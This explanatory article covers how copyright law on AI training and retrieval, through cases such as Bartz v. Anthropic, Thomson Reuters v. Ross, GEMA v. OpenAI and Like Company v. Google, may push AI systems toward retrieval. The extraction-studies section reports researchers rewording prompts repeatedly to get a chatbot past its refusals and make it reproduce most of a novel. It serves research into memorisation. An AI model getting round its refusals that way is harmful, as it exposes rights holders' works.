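# How legal pressure on training data could push AI architectures toward retrieval

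## What is the difference between what a model has learned and what it looks up?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can draw on information in its weights, the numbers inside its neural network that training adjusts and that determine its output. It can also draw on text that the surrounding software finds when someone asks a question and adds to the model's input. Many AI products use both, and a reader often cannot tell which source a given sentence came from.

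The difference now matters to lawyers as well as engineers. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), reported dozens of pending U.S. lawsuits over the use of copyrighted works in AI. Some researchers have proposed keeping contested text out of training and letting systems search it instead. Judging that proposal requires knowing what a model retains from training and what a search adds.

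### What training leaves in the weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, often billions. Those values start out random, and the output is gibberish. Training software then feeds in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks converted to numbers. At each position the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software checks which token did come next in the text and shifts the weights a little, so that this token would have scored higher. In symbols, training pushes down the sum

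L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the network gave it on the basis of the tokens before it.

The Copyright Office uses an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, "There are few people in England, I suppose". One training step on this sentence adjusts the model's weights to make "people" slightly more likely after "There are few". Another book in the training set may contain "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", which adjusts the same weights to make "sights" more likely. After enough of these adjustments, from enough documents, the weights form a general model of the language.

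Training does not separate grammar from facts. A network that reliably predicts the word after "The capital of Peru is" has weights that encode, in some form, the fact that the capital is Lima. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without looking anything up. The same weights encode facts, grammar and reasoning, with no separate list of facts, which makes a single fact hard to trace, edit or remove, as Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-LMLM*. Recall also depends on how often a fact appeared in training and on the size of the model, so models recall obscure facts least reliably.

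Sometimes a model's weights also store training text closely enough for the model to reproduce it, which is called memorisation. A single correct word is weak evidence of this. Given "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", a model might produce "foolishness" because its weights hold Dickens's sentence, or merely because an opposite of "wisdom" fits. A better test is Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence famous for being grammatical but meaningless. The Copyright Office cites researchers who tried it on Meta's Llama 3. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20% and each later word more than 90%, which general competence in English cannot explain.

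How much models memorise is disputed. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that memorisation is rare and "a bug, not a feature". Meta pointed to research that put the rate for one model at about one per cent. The Office observed that this may not be trivial, because the model's training set held more than 200 million documents. Duplicated text, repeated training on the same example, unusual text and larger models all appear to affect the rate.

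The amount a model can memorise is also limited. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion weights and estimated that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights can hold roughly 450 megabytes, far less than the text developers normally train on. They found that models memorise until this capacity is full, then memorise particular texts less and learn general patterns instead. A model can therefore store some of its training set word for word, but not all of it.

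### How a system looks something up

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means finding relevant text when someone asks a question and giving it to the model as part of its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook, introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They connected BART, a text-generating network with 400 million weights, to a datastore, which is a searchable collection of text kept outside the weights. Their system worked in five steps.

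1. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into passages of 100 words, 21 million in all.
2. A second neural network, the encoder, turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as coordinates. Training places a question near the passages likely to answer it. This step happens before anyone asks anything.
3. When a question came in, a matching encoder turned it into a vector too, and the software searched for the passages whose vectors fitted it best, typically five or ten of them.
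4. The software joined the text of each of these passages to the question.
5. BART generated an answer token by token in the ordinary way, except that the passage was now part of what it predicted from.

The last step has to reconcile several passages. Lewis and colleagues did this by weighting them:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y a possible answer and z one of the retrieved passages. The first factor measures how well the passage matches the question, and the second measures how likely the generator is to produce the answer from that passage. An answer scores highly if closely matching passages support it. Many later systems skip the weighting and place the top passages together in one long input.

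Lewis and colleagues used the question "Who is the President of Peru?" as an example. A model that relies only on its weights answers with the name that training made most probable. If Peru has changed presidents since the training text was written, the model still gives the outdated name, as fluently as it would the right one. A retrieval system turns the question into a vector, finds passages about the Peruvian presidency and generates a name with those passages as input, so its answer can be as current as its datastore.

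Lewis and colleagues tested whether changing the text a model looks up would change its answers. They asked about 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using the same model and weights with a Wikipedia index from each date. With the index from the matching year, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the other year's index, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

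Retrieval can also make up for a model's smaller size. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system answered 44.5% correctly, while T5, a model with 11 billion weights, answered 34.5% without retrieval. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) compared ten models with and without retrieved text and reports that retrieval significantly improved the smaller ones.

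### Adding a search removes nothing

Much of a retrieval system's knowledge is stored outside its datastore, though the experiment with world leaders might suggest otherwise. When Lewis and colleagues had their system write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, the clue named *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*. The retrieved passages influenced the first word of each title, but the system completed the titles without depending on any particular passage. BART on its own also finished the first title when given only "The Sun". On Natural Questions, the system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it.

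Adding retrieval to a model does not remove the knowledge stored in its weights. If a model has memorised a chapter of a novel, the chapter remains in the weights after a developer connects the model to a search engine, and deleting the novel from the retrieval datastore does not remove it. To reduce what the weights store, the developer must leave text out of training, change how the model trains on it, or attempt unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been used.

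Existing designs differ mainly in how far they go beyond adding lookup to an ordinary model. The simplest design adds web search. The Copyright Office describes how Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can answer a question about which show won outstanding drama at the 2024 Emmys. The model generates search queries, the system sends them to an outside search engine and collects the full text of the top articles, and the model answers with that text in its input. The search does not change how the model was trained. Other systems replace the open web with a collection that the user already owns. *KARLA* (2026), for instance, describes a way to train a model to query an existing knowledge base, which is an organised store of facts.

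Feldman and colleagues, at Cornell University, went much further. Their software marks the stretches of training text that state facts and leaves the tokens in those stretches out of the sum L, so training does not reward the model for predicting them. Instead, the model learns to produce a special marker wherever a fact is needed. The system uses the network's internal state at that marker as the search vector and inserts the best-matching entry from the datastore before the model continues writing.

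The largest version had 360 million weights and a datastore of facts from Wikipedia. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, it scored 21.7 with lookups and 0.5 when the researchers blocked them. That drop shows how heavily the model relied on its datastore, but it is weak evidence of how much was kept out of the weights, because an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored only 1.3. TriviaQA, an easier set, is more informative. The model scored 36.9 with lookups and 9.2 without them, while the ordinary model scored 18.6. On PopQA, which concentrates on obscure subjects, the model without lookups scored 17.3, nearly the same as the ordinary model's 18.9. The method seems to keep a good part of the facts, but not all of them, out of the weights, and nobody has yet shown that it works in a model of commercial size.

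Retrieval takes storage and computing time, so there is also an incentive to move retrieved material into a model's trained parameters. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) presents a design in which a model first answers with retrieved evidence in its input. An added set of numbers is then trained to reproduce the effect of that evidence, so that later questions need no search. In this way, text that entered a system only for lookup can end up in trained parameters.

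### Four legal ideas

Copyright gives the owner of a work several exclusive rights, including the right to make copies, known as the right of reproduction. It protects expression but not facts. According to the Copyright Office's analysis, developers make copies when they download and prepare a training set, and again when they run the training. The weights may also be a copy if the model has memorised protected text, though early court rulings diverged on this. Retrieval involves the right of reproduction too, because works are copied when a developer loads them into a datastore in advance or when a system fetches a web page to answer a question.

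Fair use is a defence in United States law that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts decide each case by weighing four statutory factors together: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of the work the user took; and the effect on the work's market or value. Whoever did the copying must prove that it was fair. Because the same act of copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, the Copyright Office holds that different uses during development and deployment need separate consideration, and a developer who wins on training could still lose on retrieval.

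The European Union relies on a narrower rule, which covers text and data mining. EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database, defines this in *Copyright and related rights in the Digital Single Market* as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) provides copyright exceptions for it. Under Article 4, *Exception or limitation for text and data mining*, anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions have a separate exception.

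Privacy law protects the people a text describes, whoever wrote it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, gives individuals a right to have personal data about them erased "without undue delay". The right applies only in certain cases, such as when an organisation no longer needs the data, processed them unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. It has exceptions, including freedom of expression, some scientific research and the defence of legal claims.

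### The proposal

One proposal is to train a model on low-risk text and have it look up the rest. The model's weights come only from an open-licence corpus, meaning text that is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Copyrighted books, news and private records go into a datastore, which the system reads only while answering. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) built such a system in *SILO Language Models*. They argued that a datastore can show which text an answer drew on and lets an owner withdraw a work by deleting it. They expected the design to lower legal risk and strengthen a fair use defence, but not to remove the risk entirely. A variant would add a licensed corpus, meaning text used under a negotiated and usually paid agreement with its rights holders. A chatbot with web search does not follow this design if its weights come from contested text.

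## What copyright liability does training on protected text create?

A developer that trains on protected text may infringe copyright in three separate ways: by obtaining copies unlawfully (for example, from a pirate site), by copying the text during training, and by duplicating or distributing weights that contain a memorised work.

Rights holders have argued that AI developers break the law by using pirated books, by training on protected text, and by keeping that text in the model's weights. Only the last two complaints give a developer a legal reason to keep text out of training, because it can avoid piracy by buying the books. Rights holders had filed more than 100 copyright cases against AI companies by June 2026, according to *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents them.

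### How the developer got its copies

The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic* was for piracy. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries such as Library Genesis. It had also bought print books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the downloads and scans in a permanent digital library and used parts of it for training.

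In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled on each of these uses separately. Training on the books was fair use. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed. Keeping the pirated books was not fair use, and Alsup did not accept that a later fair use would excuse the piracy.

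That left the pirated copies for trial, and Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of a large class. The eventual settlement covered nearly half a million works. US courts can award $750 to $150,000 per work without proof of actual loss, with the highest sums available only for wilful infringement, so Anthropic could in theory have owed more than $70 billion for those works. It settled for about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026 and that Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files.

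Anthropic paid the settlement because of how it acquired books, although people often cite it as the price of training on them. Under Alsup's ruling, the company could have bought second-hand copies, typically for a few dollars each, and scanned and trained on them without paying the authors anything. This gives developers an incentive to buy books, but buying them does not move their text from the weights to a datastore.

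Other judges may not treat acquisition as a separate wrong. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court considered Meta's downloads from pirate libraries together with the training they served, and found the whole use fair on the evidence presented. He left open a claim that Meta had also uploaded parts of the books to others while downloading them. Matthew Sag, a law professor who supports fair use for training, takes a similar position in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). He argues that getting text from disreputable sources bears on the market-harm factor and is not a distinct use.

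Developers can also be sued over how they acquired text that nobody pirated. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it scraped their sites in breach of the terms of service and bypassed technical protection measures. If such claims succeed, a developer could be liable for how it collected a page even if training on that page was fair.

### The copying done in training

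Fair use is the central question in most of the American cases. Its first factor depends largely on whether a use is transformative, meaning that it gives the copied material a new purpose or character. Judge Alsup found training plainly transformative. Anthropic had used the books to train its model, Claude, to write new text, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their work.

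Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but warned that training on protected works without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta over its Llama models. Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative, so the outcome depended on market harm, and he rejected the authors' two main arguments on that point. They argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but the evidence showed that it would produce no more than about 50 words of any of them, even with prompts designed to extract the text. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria called this circular because every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a possible fee, so counting that fee as harm would defeat every fair use defence.

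Chhabria thought the authors might have won with a different argument, market dilution, if they had supported it with evidence. A model trained on romance novels can produce enormous numbers of new ones at almost no cost. Even if none of them copied a sentence from an existing novel, together they could take readers and income from the authors whose books the model was trained on. Chhabria thought this harm could often decide a case for the rights holder, and the U.S. Copyright Office has also accepted the theory.

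The main objection is that copyright protects authors from copying, not from competition. Alsup compared the complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well will lead to more competing books. Sag argues that the harm is speculative and collective, and fits poorly with a right that belongs to individual owners. Chhabria replied to Alsup that no class of pupils can flood a market the way a model can. That seems right about the economics, but it is still hard to prove that copying a particular book caused the harm. A model trained on a million books would write much the same romance novels if any one of those books had been left out. An author who sues alone therefore has to persuade the court to count the effect of all the copying together, or show that the model's output competes with that author's books in particular.

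### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The first federal appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use went against the developer. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit decided in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). The court hears appeals from Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands.

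Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judicial opinion. Ross built a rival search engine that answered lawyers' questions, typed in ordinary language, with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, none of them under copyright. To train it, Ross hired a contractor to write roughly 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the contractor labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The contractor's staff used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and the passages they labelled "great" were most often those Westlaw had linked to the same headnotes. The courts found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

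Ross argued that it had never shown a headnote to anyone. The court accepted that training software on headnotes was arguably a slightly different use from displaying them, but considered the training's purpose. Westlaw uses headnotes to help lawyers find law, and Ross used them to build a product that does the same. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, quotes the court's conclusion that the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions but used the headnotes because that was quicker. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Ross took only a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but this did not help its case because each one is a complete work. The market factor also favoured Thomson Reuters, because Ross advertised against Westlaw and hoped to replace it.

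How far this applies to generative AI is disputed. The court describes Ross's system as "not a generative AI", because it only returned existing passages and created no new expression, and calls the dispute an ordinary copyright case. Before the case was argued, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed to two more differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: headnotes are not very creative, and Ross competed more directly with the owner of the text. A chatbot developer can say that its product does many things that a novel or a newspaper does not. But the court asked what the finished product does and whom it competes with, and that approach could hurt a developer whose chatbot summarises the news. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the Copyright Alliance's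 view in its title. On the other side, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when an idea can take only a few forms.

The court's treatment of licensing may matter most for other cases. In a passage Mills quotes, the court found that the market for licensing headnotes as AI training text "is rapidly developing". It also noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its own AI products on them. The lack of licences to outsiders did not prove that there was no market. Mills concludes that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That overstates the ruling, which also rested on Ross's direct competition with Thomson Reuters and the very similar purpose of its use. The ruling also conflicts less with *Kadrey* than it seems to. Courts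 have long held that an owner cannot claim lost licence fees for a transformative use, and Chhabria found Meta's use transformative, while the Third Circuit found that Ross's barely was. The growing trade in training licences will therefore count against a chatbot developer if a court decides that the training is not very transformative, but it may matter little if the court decides the opposite.

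The case also shows that using retrieval does not necessarily avoid liability. Ross's product was a retrieval system whose datastore contained no copyrighted text. Its liability arose from training the component that matched questions to passages. Retrieval-augmented generation depends on a similar component, the encoder, which commonly learns from pairs of questions and suitable passages. A developer who fills a datastore with public-domain text can still infringe by building those pairs from another company's protected questions, summaries or annotations.

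### The case against OpenAI

The next large test is *In re OpenAI*, which combines lawsuits by *The New York Times*, other publishers and authors before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. Both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on points whose essential facts are undisputed. Stein had not ruled as of 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The Third Circuit's decision does not bind a New York court.

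The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. A separate award for each at the $750 minimum would total $8.1 billion, but US law treats the parts of a compilation as a single work, which could greatly reduce the number of awards. Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* reports that, according to experts, news organisations must prove that chatbots use their prose, not just the facts in it, or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism.

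The US government has backed OpenAI's fair use defence, telling the court that training generative tools on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Sag argues that the licences publishers have sold so far do not establish a wider market, because they gave access to text or avoided litigation, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. The foundation agrees that OpenAI's training was probably fair use but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If Stein took that view, the law would favour training over retrieval, but the proposal to move text into a datastore is based on the opposite assumption.

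### Whether the weights are a copy

Training happens in one place, but the model is then distributed to other countries and companies. A claim that the model's weights are a copy can therefore succeed where a claim about training cannot. In November 2025, two European courts ruled within a week of each other on whether weights are a copy, and they reached different conclusions.

*Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a London case, concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" which Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that it must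 contain a copy to qualify, and Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's photographs. It was not enough that the developer had used copies to produce the weights. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court considered the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists, had shown that ChatGPT would give the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the model's weights contained the lyrics and that this was reproduction under copyright law. Lyrics held as probabilities spread across many numbers still counted as a copy, because people could perceive the work with technical help. The court also held that the European Union's text and data mining exception did not apply. It reasoned that the exception covers copies a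 developer makes to analyse text, and that a model that retains whole lyrics has gone beyond analysis. It held OpenAI, not the users who typed the requests, responsible for the lyrics in the answers. The judgment was open to appeal.

The London and Munich rulings conflict largely because their facts differed. The London court proceeded on the basis that the model stored none of the works, while the Munich court had evidence of lyrics the model had reproduced. Under either court's approach, it is hard to call a model a copy of a work if it has memorised no part of that work. The legal risk from a model's weights therefore depends on how much the model has memorised, which researchers can measure.

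### What extraction experiments have found

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested models whose weights anyone can download. They divided each book into overlapping stretches of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They could do this without generating any text, by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens. A result above 50% requires an average probability of almost 99% per token, which is very unlikely unless the model has memorised the passage.

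By that standard, the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. An earlier Llama model of similar size had memorised 4.4%. Most books gave much lower figures. The figure was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, whose author, Richard Kadrey, sued Meta, which is consistent with the lack of evidence in that case. This variation makes class actions harder, because a claim that the weights contain a copy may be strong for J. K. Rowling and nearly hopeless for most other authors.

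Commercial chatbots are harder to test because outsiders cannot see the probabilities and developers add safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four such models the opening of a book, asked them to continue, and then repeatedly asked for more. They measured how much of the book each model reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word blocks. For the first Harry Potter novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, but only after the researchers altered the opening request many times to get past its refusals. GPT-4.1 stopped early, at 4.0%. Newer models have replaced all four, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but they show that a model may have nearly all of a book in its weights even if it normally refuses to recite it.

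### Memorisation and infringement are different questions

Extraction results do not show whether anyone has infringed copyright. A model may memorise the King James Bible, a licensed article or a phrase too short for copyright to protect, and none of that infringes. Even a memorised novel may be a lawful copy if fair use covers it. Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Claude's weights held compressed copies of the authors' books, and still found the training fair. Training can also infringe when the model cannot reproduce protected text. Ross lost although its search engine could not output headnotes.

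The effort needed to extract a text may also matter. Sag argues that courts should judge whether a use is transformative by a model's outputs under realistic conditions. On that view, a chapter that appears only after thousands of adversarial prompts is weak evidence of what ordinary users receive, and filters on a chatbot's answers would count in the developer's favour. This argument is weakest for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the filters and the developer has distributed whatever the weights contain. In a country whose courts follow the Munich reasoning, filters would not remove liability for the weights, and the developer would have to prevent the memorisation, for example by removing duplicates from the training set or leaving the work out.

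### The European duty to disclose training content

Rights holders have trouble starting a case when they do not know what a developer trained on. The European Union's AI Act reduces that difficulty. Since August 2025 it has required developers that put new general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of the content used for training, wherever the training took place. Developers have until August 2027 to do the same for models that were on the market before then. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply.

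Under the Commission's template, a developer's summary lists the large public datasets it used and the internet domains from which it scraped the most text, generally the top 10% by volume, but need not list individual works. A newspaper may learn that a developer scraped its site heavily, and can check whether the newspaper had opted out of text and data mining at the time. A novelist learns much less, unless the summary names a dataset known to contain pirated books. Either would still have to prove copying and overcome any defence, but could use the summary to decide whom to sue, including in an American court if the training took place there.

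Developers have to disclose less about licensed text. They report in the template whether they have licences with rights holders, but not the details of each agreement. The duty concerns training, so it does not cover text that a system only looks up while answering. A developer that moves a publisher's articles from its training set to a datastore no longer has to account for them in the summary, whether or not it has permission to use them.

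## Does copyright law treat retrieval more leniently than training?

Copyright law does not generally treat retrieval more leniently than training. In 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that retrieval can be harder to defend than training, and in November 2026 an adviser to the European Union's highest court took a similar view of chatbots that answer questions about the news. Min and colleagues had instead expected a datastore to strengthen a developer's fair use defence. Retrieval does have one legal advantage, because much of the risk depends on how the system obtains each text and how closely its answers follow it, and a developer can change both without retraining the model.

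### Where a retrieval system copies an article

Suppose a local newspaper publishes a story online about a council's plan to close a swimming pool, and someone asks a chatbot what the council decided. The system may copy the story at four points.

1. Crawl: a program called a crawler requests the page from the newspaper's server and saves the text. Some systems do this in advance, and others do it only when a question comes in.
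2. Index: the software adds the story to the datastore, usually keeping its full wording as well as the vectors. This copy may last for months. A system that fetches pages live can do without it, though the search engine it relies on will normally have an index of its own.
3. Model input: the software places the best passages, or the whole story, beside the question. This copy may last only seconds, unless the operator keeps a log.
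4. Answer: the model writes a reply. "The council voted to close the pool in March" repeats a fact, which copyright does not protect. A reply that retells the story in the same order and with the reporter's phrasing may copy protected expression.

Training and retrieval both begin with a crawl, but training uses a news story as one of millions of examples of how people write, while a retrieval system selects it for what it reports. Retrieval makes copying easier to prove, because the operator's records can show which article was in the input when the model wrote the answer.

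The copy in the model's input may be too short-lived to infringe copyright. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York ruled that data held in a buffer for 1.2 seconds did not last long enough to count as a copy. European law exempts some transient copies that are essential to a technical process. Neither rule does much to protect a datastore that keeps articles for months.

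### *Like Company v. Google*: the remarks on training

Like Company runs Hungarian news portals that earn money from advertising. It sued Google in a Budapest court, alleging that Google had trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the portals' articles, and that Gemini had repeated those articles to users between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The case was the first on generative AI to reach that court.

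The claim rests on Article 15 of the 2019 directive that contains the text and data mining exception, not on copyright in the usual sense. Article 15 gives press publishers their own right over the online use of their publications, which lasts for two years and does not cover hyperlinks or very short extracts. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it was not claiming copyright in the articles.

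Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the judges decide, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the judges not to answer the training questions, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton* had already called the connection between the training issue and the facts "spurious at best".

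Szpunar also discussed training, for completeness. In his view, it does involve copying protected works, but the text and data mining exception generally permits this if access is lawful and the rightsholder has not opted out. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he read lawful access as ruling out obvious pirate sites and getting around technical protection. He accepted two forms of opt-out: an entry in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages of a website to leave alone, and Google's separate Google-Extended instruction. Even a sentence in a site's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

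He also considered the three-step test, which limits copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner, and concluded that it did not change the result. Yet he accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue, as Schrepel (2026) points out in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. The Third Circuit counted a developing licensing market against Ross.

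These remarks carry less weight than the rest of the opinion because Szpunar (2026) warned in the introduction to *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. Memorised text may remain in dispute, because the Munich court refused to apply the same exception to a model that had retained whole song lyrics.

### *Like Company v. Google*: when an answer infringes

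Szpunar treated retrieval as an online use, so the publishers' right applies whenever Gemini fetches an article to answer a question. Not every such answer is unlawful, because the right protects the publisher's investment in producing the article and the article's form of expression, but not the news itself.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), a chatbot may infringe a publisher's right of reproduction in either of two ways. The first is by reaching an article unlawfully, in particular by circumventing an effective technical measure, such as a paywall, that restricts access or scraping. This may infringe even if the chatbot's answer contains only facts. The second is by reusing the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. An answer based on a freely available page infringes only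 in this second way, so it may report the article's facts. Rijo notes that paraphrasing does not by itself make an answer lawful.

Publishers also have a right to control whether others make their articles available to the public. In Szpunar's view, a chatbot normally infringes that right when its answers to relevant questions systematically contain an article's expression to the same recognisable degree. A single such answer would therefore be weaker evidence of infringement than repeated ones.

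Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if infringing uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. He did not list the measures, but KIberblick suggests instructing the model not to quote, capping the length of borrowed passages, and comparing a draft answer with the original. Schrepel reports that Szpunar thought Google seemed to have appropriate measures in place.

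Google argued that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone has implicitly agreed to let chatbots use them. Szpunar rejected this argument because Google uses the same crawlers for its chatbot and its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them may lose its place in search results.

The example Like Company gave appears to fail his test. In July 2023 one of the company's portals reported that a Hungarian singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article. According to Rijo, Gemini described a 25-metre pool on the Tihany peninsula and mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment. The article contained none of this. It is hard to say that a largely invented answer copies the article's expression, though it may mislead readers and embarrass the publisher.

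The opinion does not bind the court, but the judges often follow such advice. They had not ruled by late November 2026, when Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation. The judgment will bind the Hungarian court and other national courts that face the same question.

A rights holder who sues for ordinary copyright infringement might not need to show that the answer replaces the article. In *Infopaq* (2009), a case about a Danish service that extracted passages from newspapers, the Court of Justice held that copying 11 words can infringe if those words express the author's own intellectual creation. A newspaper that owns the copyright in its reporting could rely on that rule even if its claim under the publishers' right failed.

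### Criticism of the opinion

Schrepel, who studies competition law, thinks the opinion favours Google too much. Szpunar reasoned that publishers would have a strong bargaining position because chatbots need the press to answer questions about the news. Schrepel replies that a publisher that blocks Google may disappear from the search engine that brings most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses one newspaper can use another. Schrepel also counted 34 assertions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source.

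This is a serious objection to the claim that publishers can protect themselves, because Szpunar himself recognised the problem with blocking when he rejected implied consent. It is a weaker objection to his test for infringement, because a court can decide whether an answer copies an article's expression without knowing who would win a negotiation. If publishers are too weak to refuse, competition law may offer a better remedy than a broader right over news.

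Other lawyers would allow retrieval more freely. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), which Google funded, Bonadio and Guadamuz argue that summaries paraphrasing an article within "very short extracts" fall outside the publishers' right. That would protect a two-sentence answer but not necessarily a long retelling. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, asked the judges to be cautious. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026), Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues call the publisher's complaint plausible but the Hungarian court's reference problematic.

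### Why the Copyright Office distinguished retrieval from training

American law makes a similar distinction under fair use. In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office wrote that training a general-purpose model on a large, varied collection will often be transformative. It considered retrieval less likely to be transformative when the purpose is to summarize or abridge the retrieved works, such as news articles, rather than link to them.

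The reasoning depends on the purpose of each use. A newspaper publishes the swimming pool story to tell people what the council decided. Retrieval uses the story for the same purpose, while training uses it to adjust a model that can later draft a contract or translate a poem. Retrieval also affects the market more directly, because a reader who gets the full story from a chatbot has little reason to visit the newspaper's site.

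The Office's report is not binding, and its reasoning does not cover every kind of retrieval. A system that uses a repair manual to diagnose a fault, or checks a thousand articles to count how often councils close pools, does something the original texts did not. The case against retrieval is strongest when the system gives readers a shorter version of the same work.

### The dispute over summaries

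The central issue in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere* is whether a summary can infringe copyright. A group of publishers that includes Condé Nast, *The Atlantic* and the *Guardian* sued Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, in New York in February 2025. They complained about both word-for-word copies of their articles and "substitutive summaries", which change the wording but, the publishers say, take so much from an article that they replace it.

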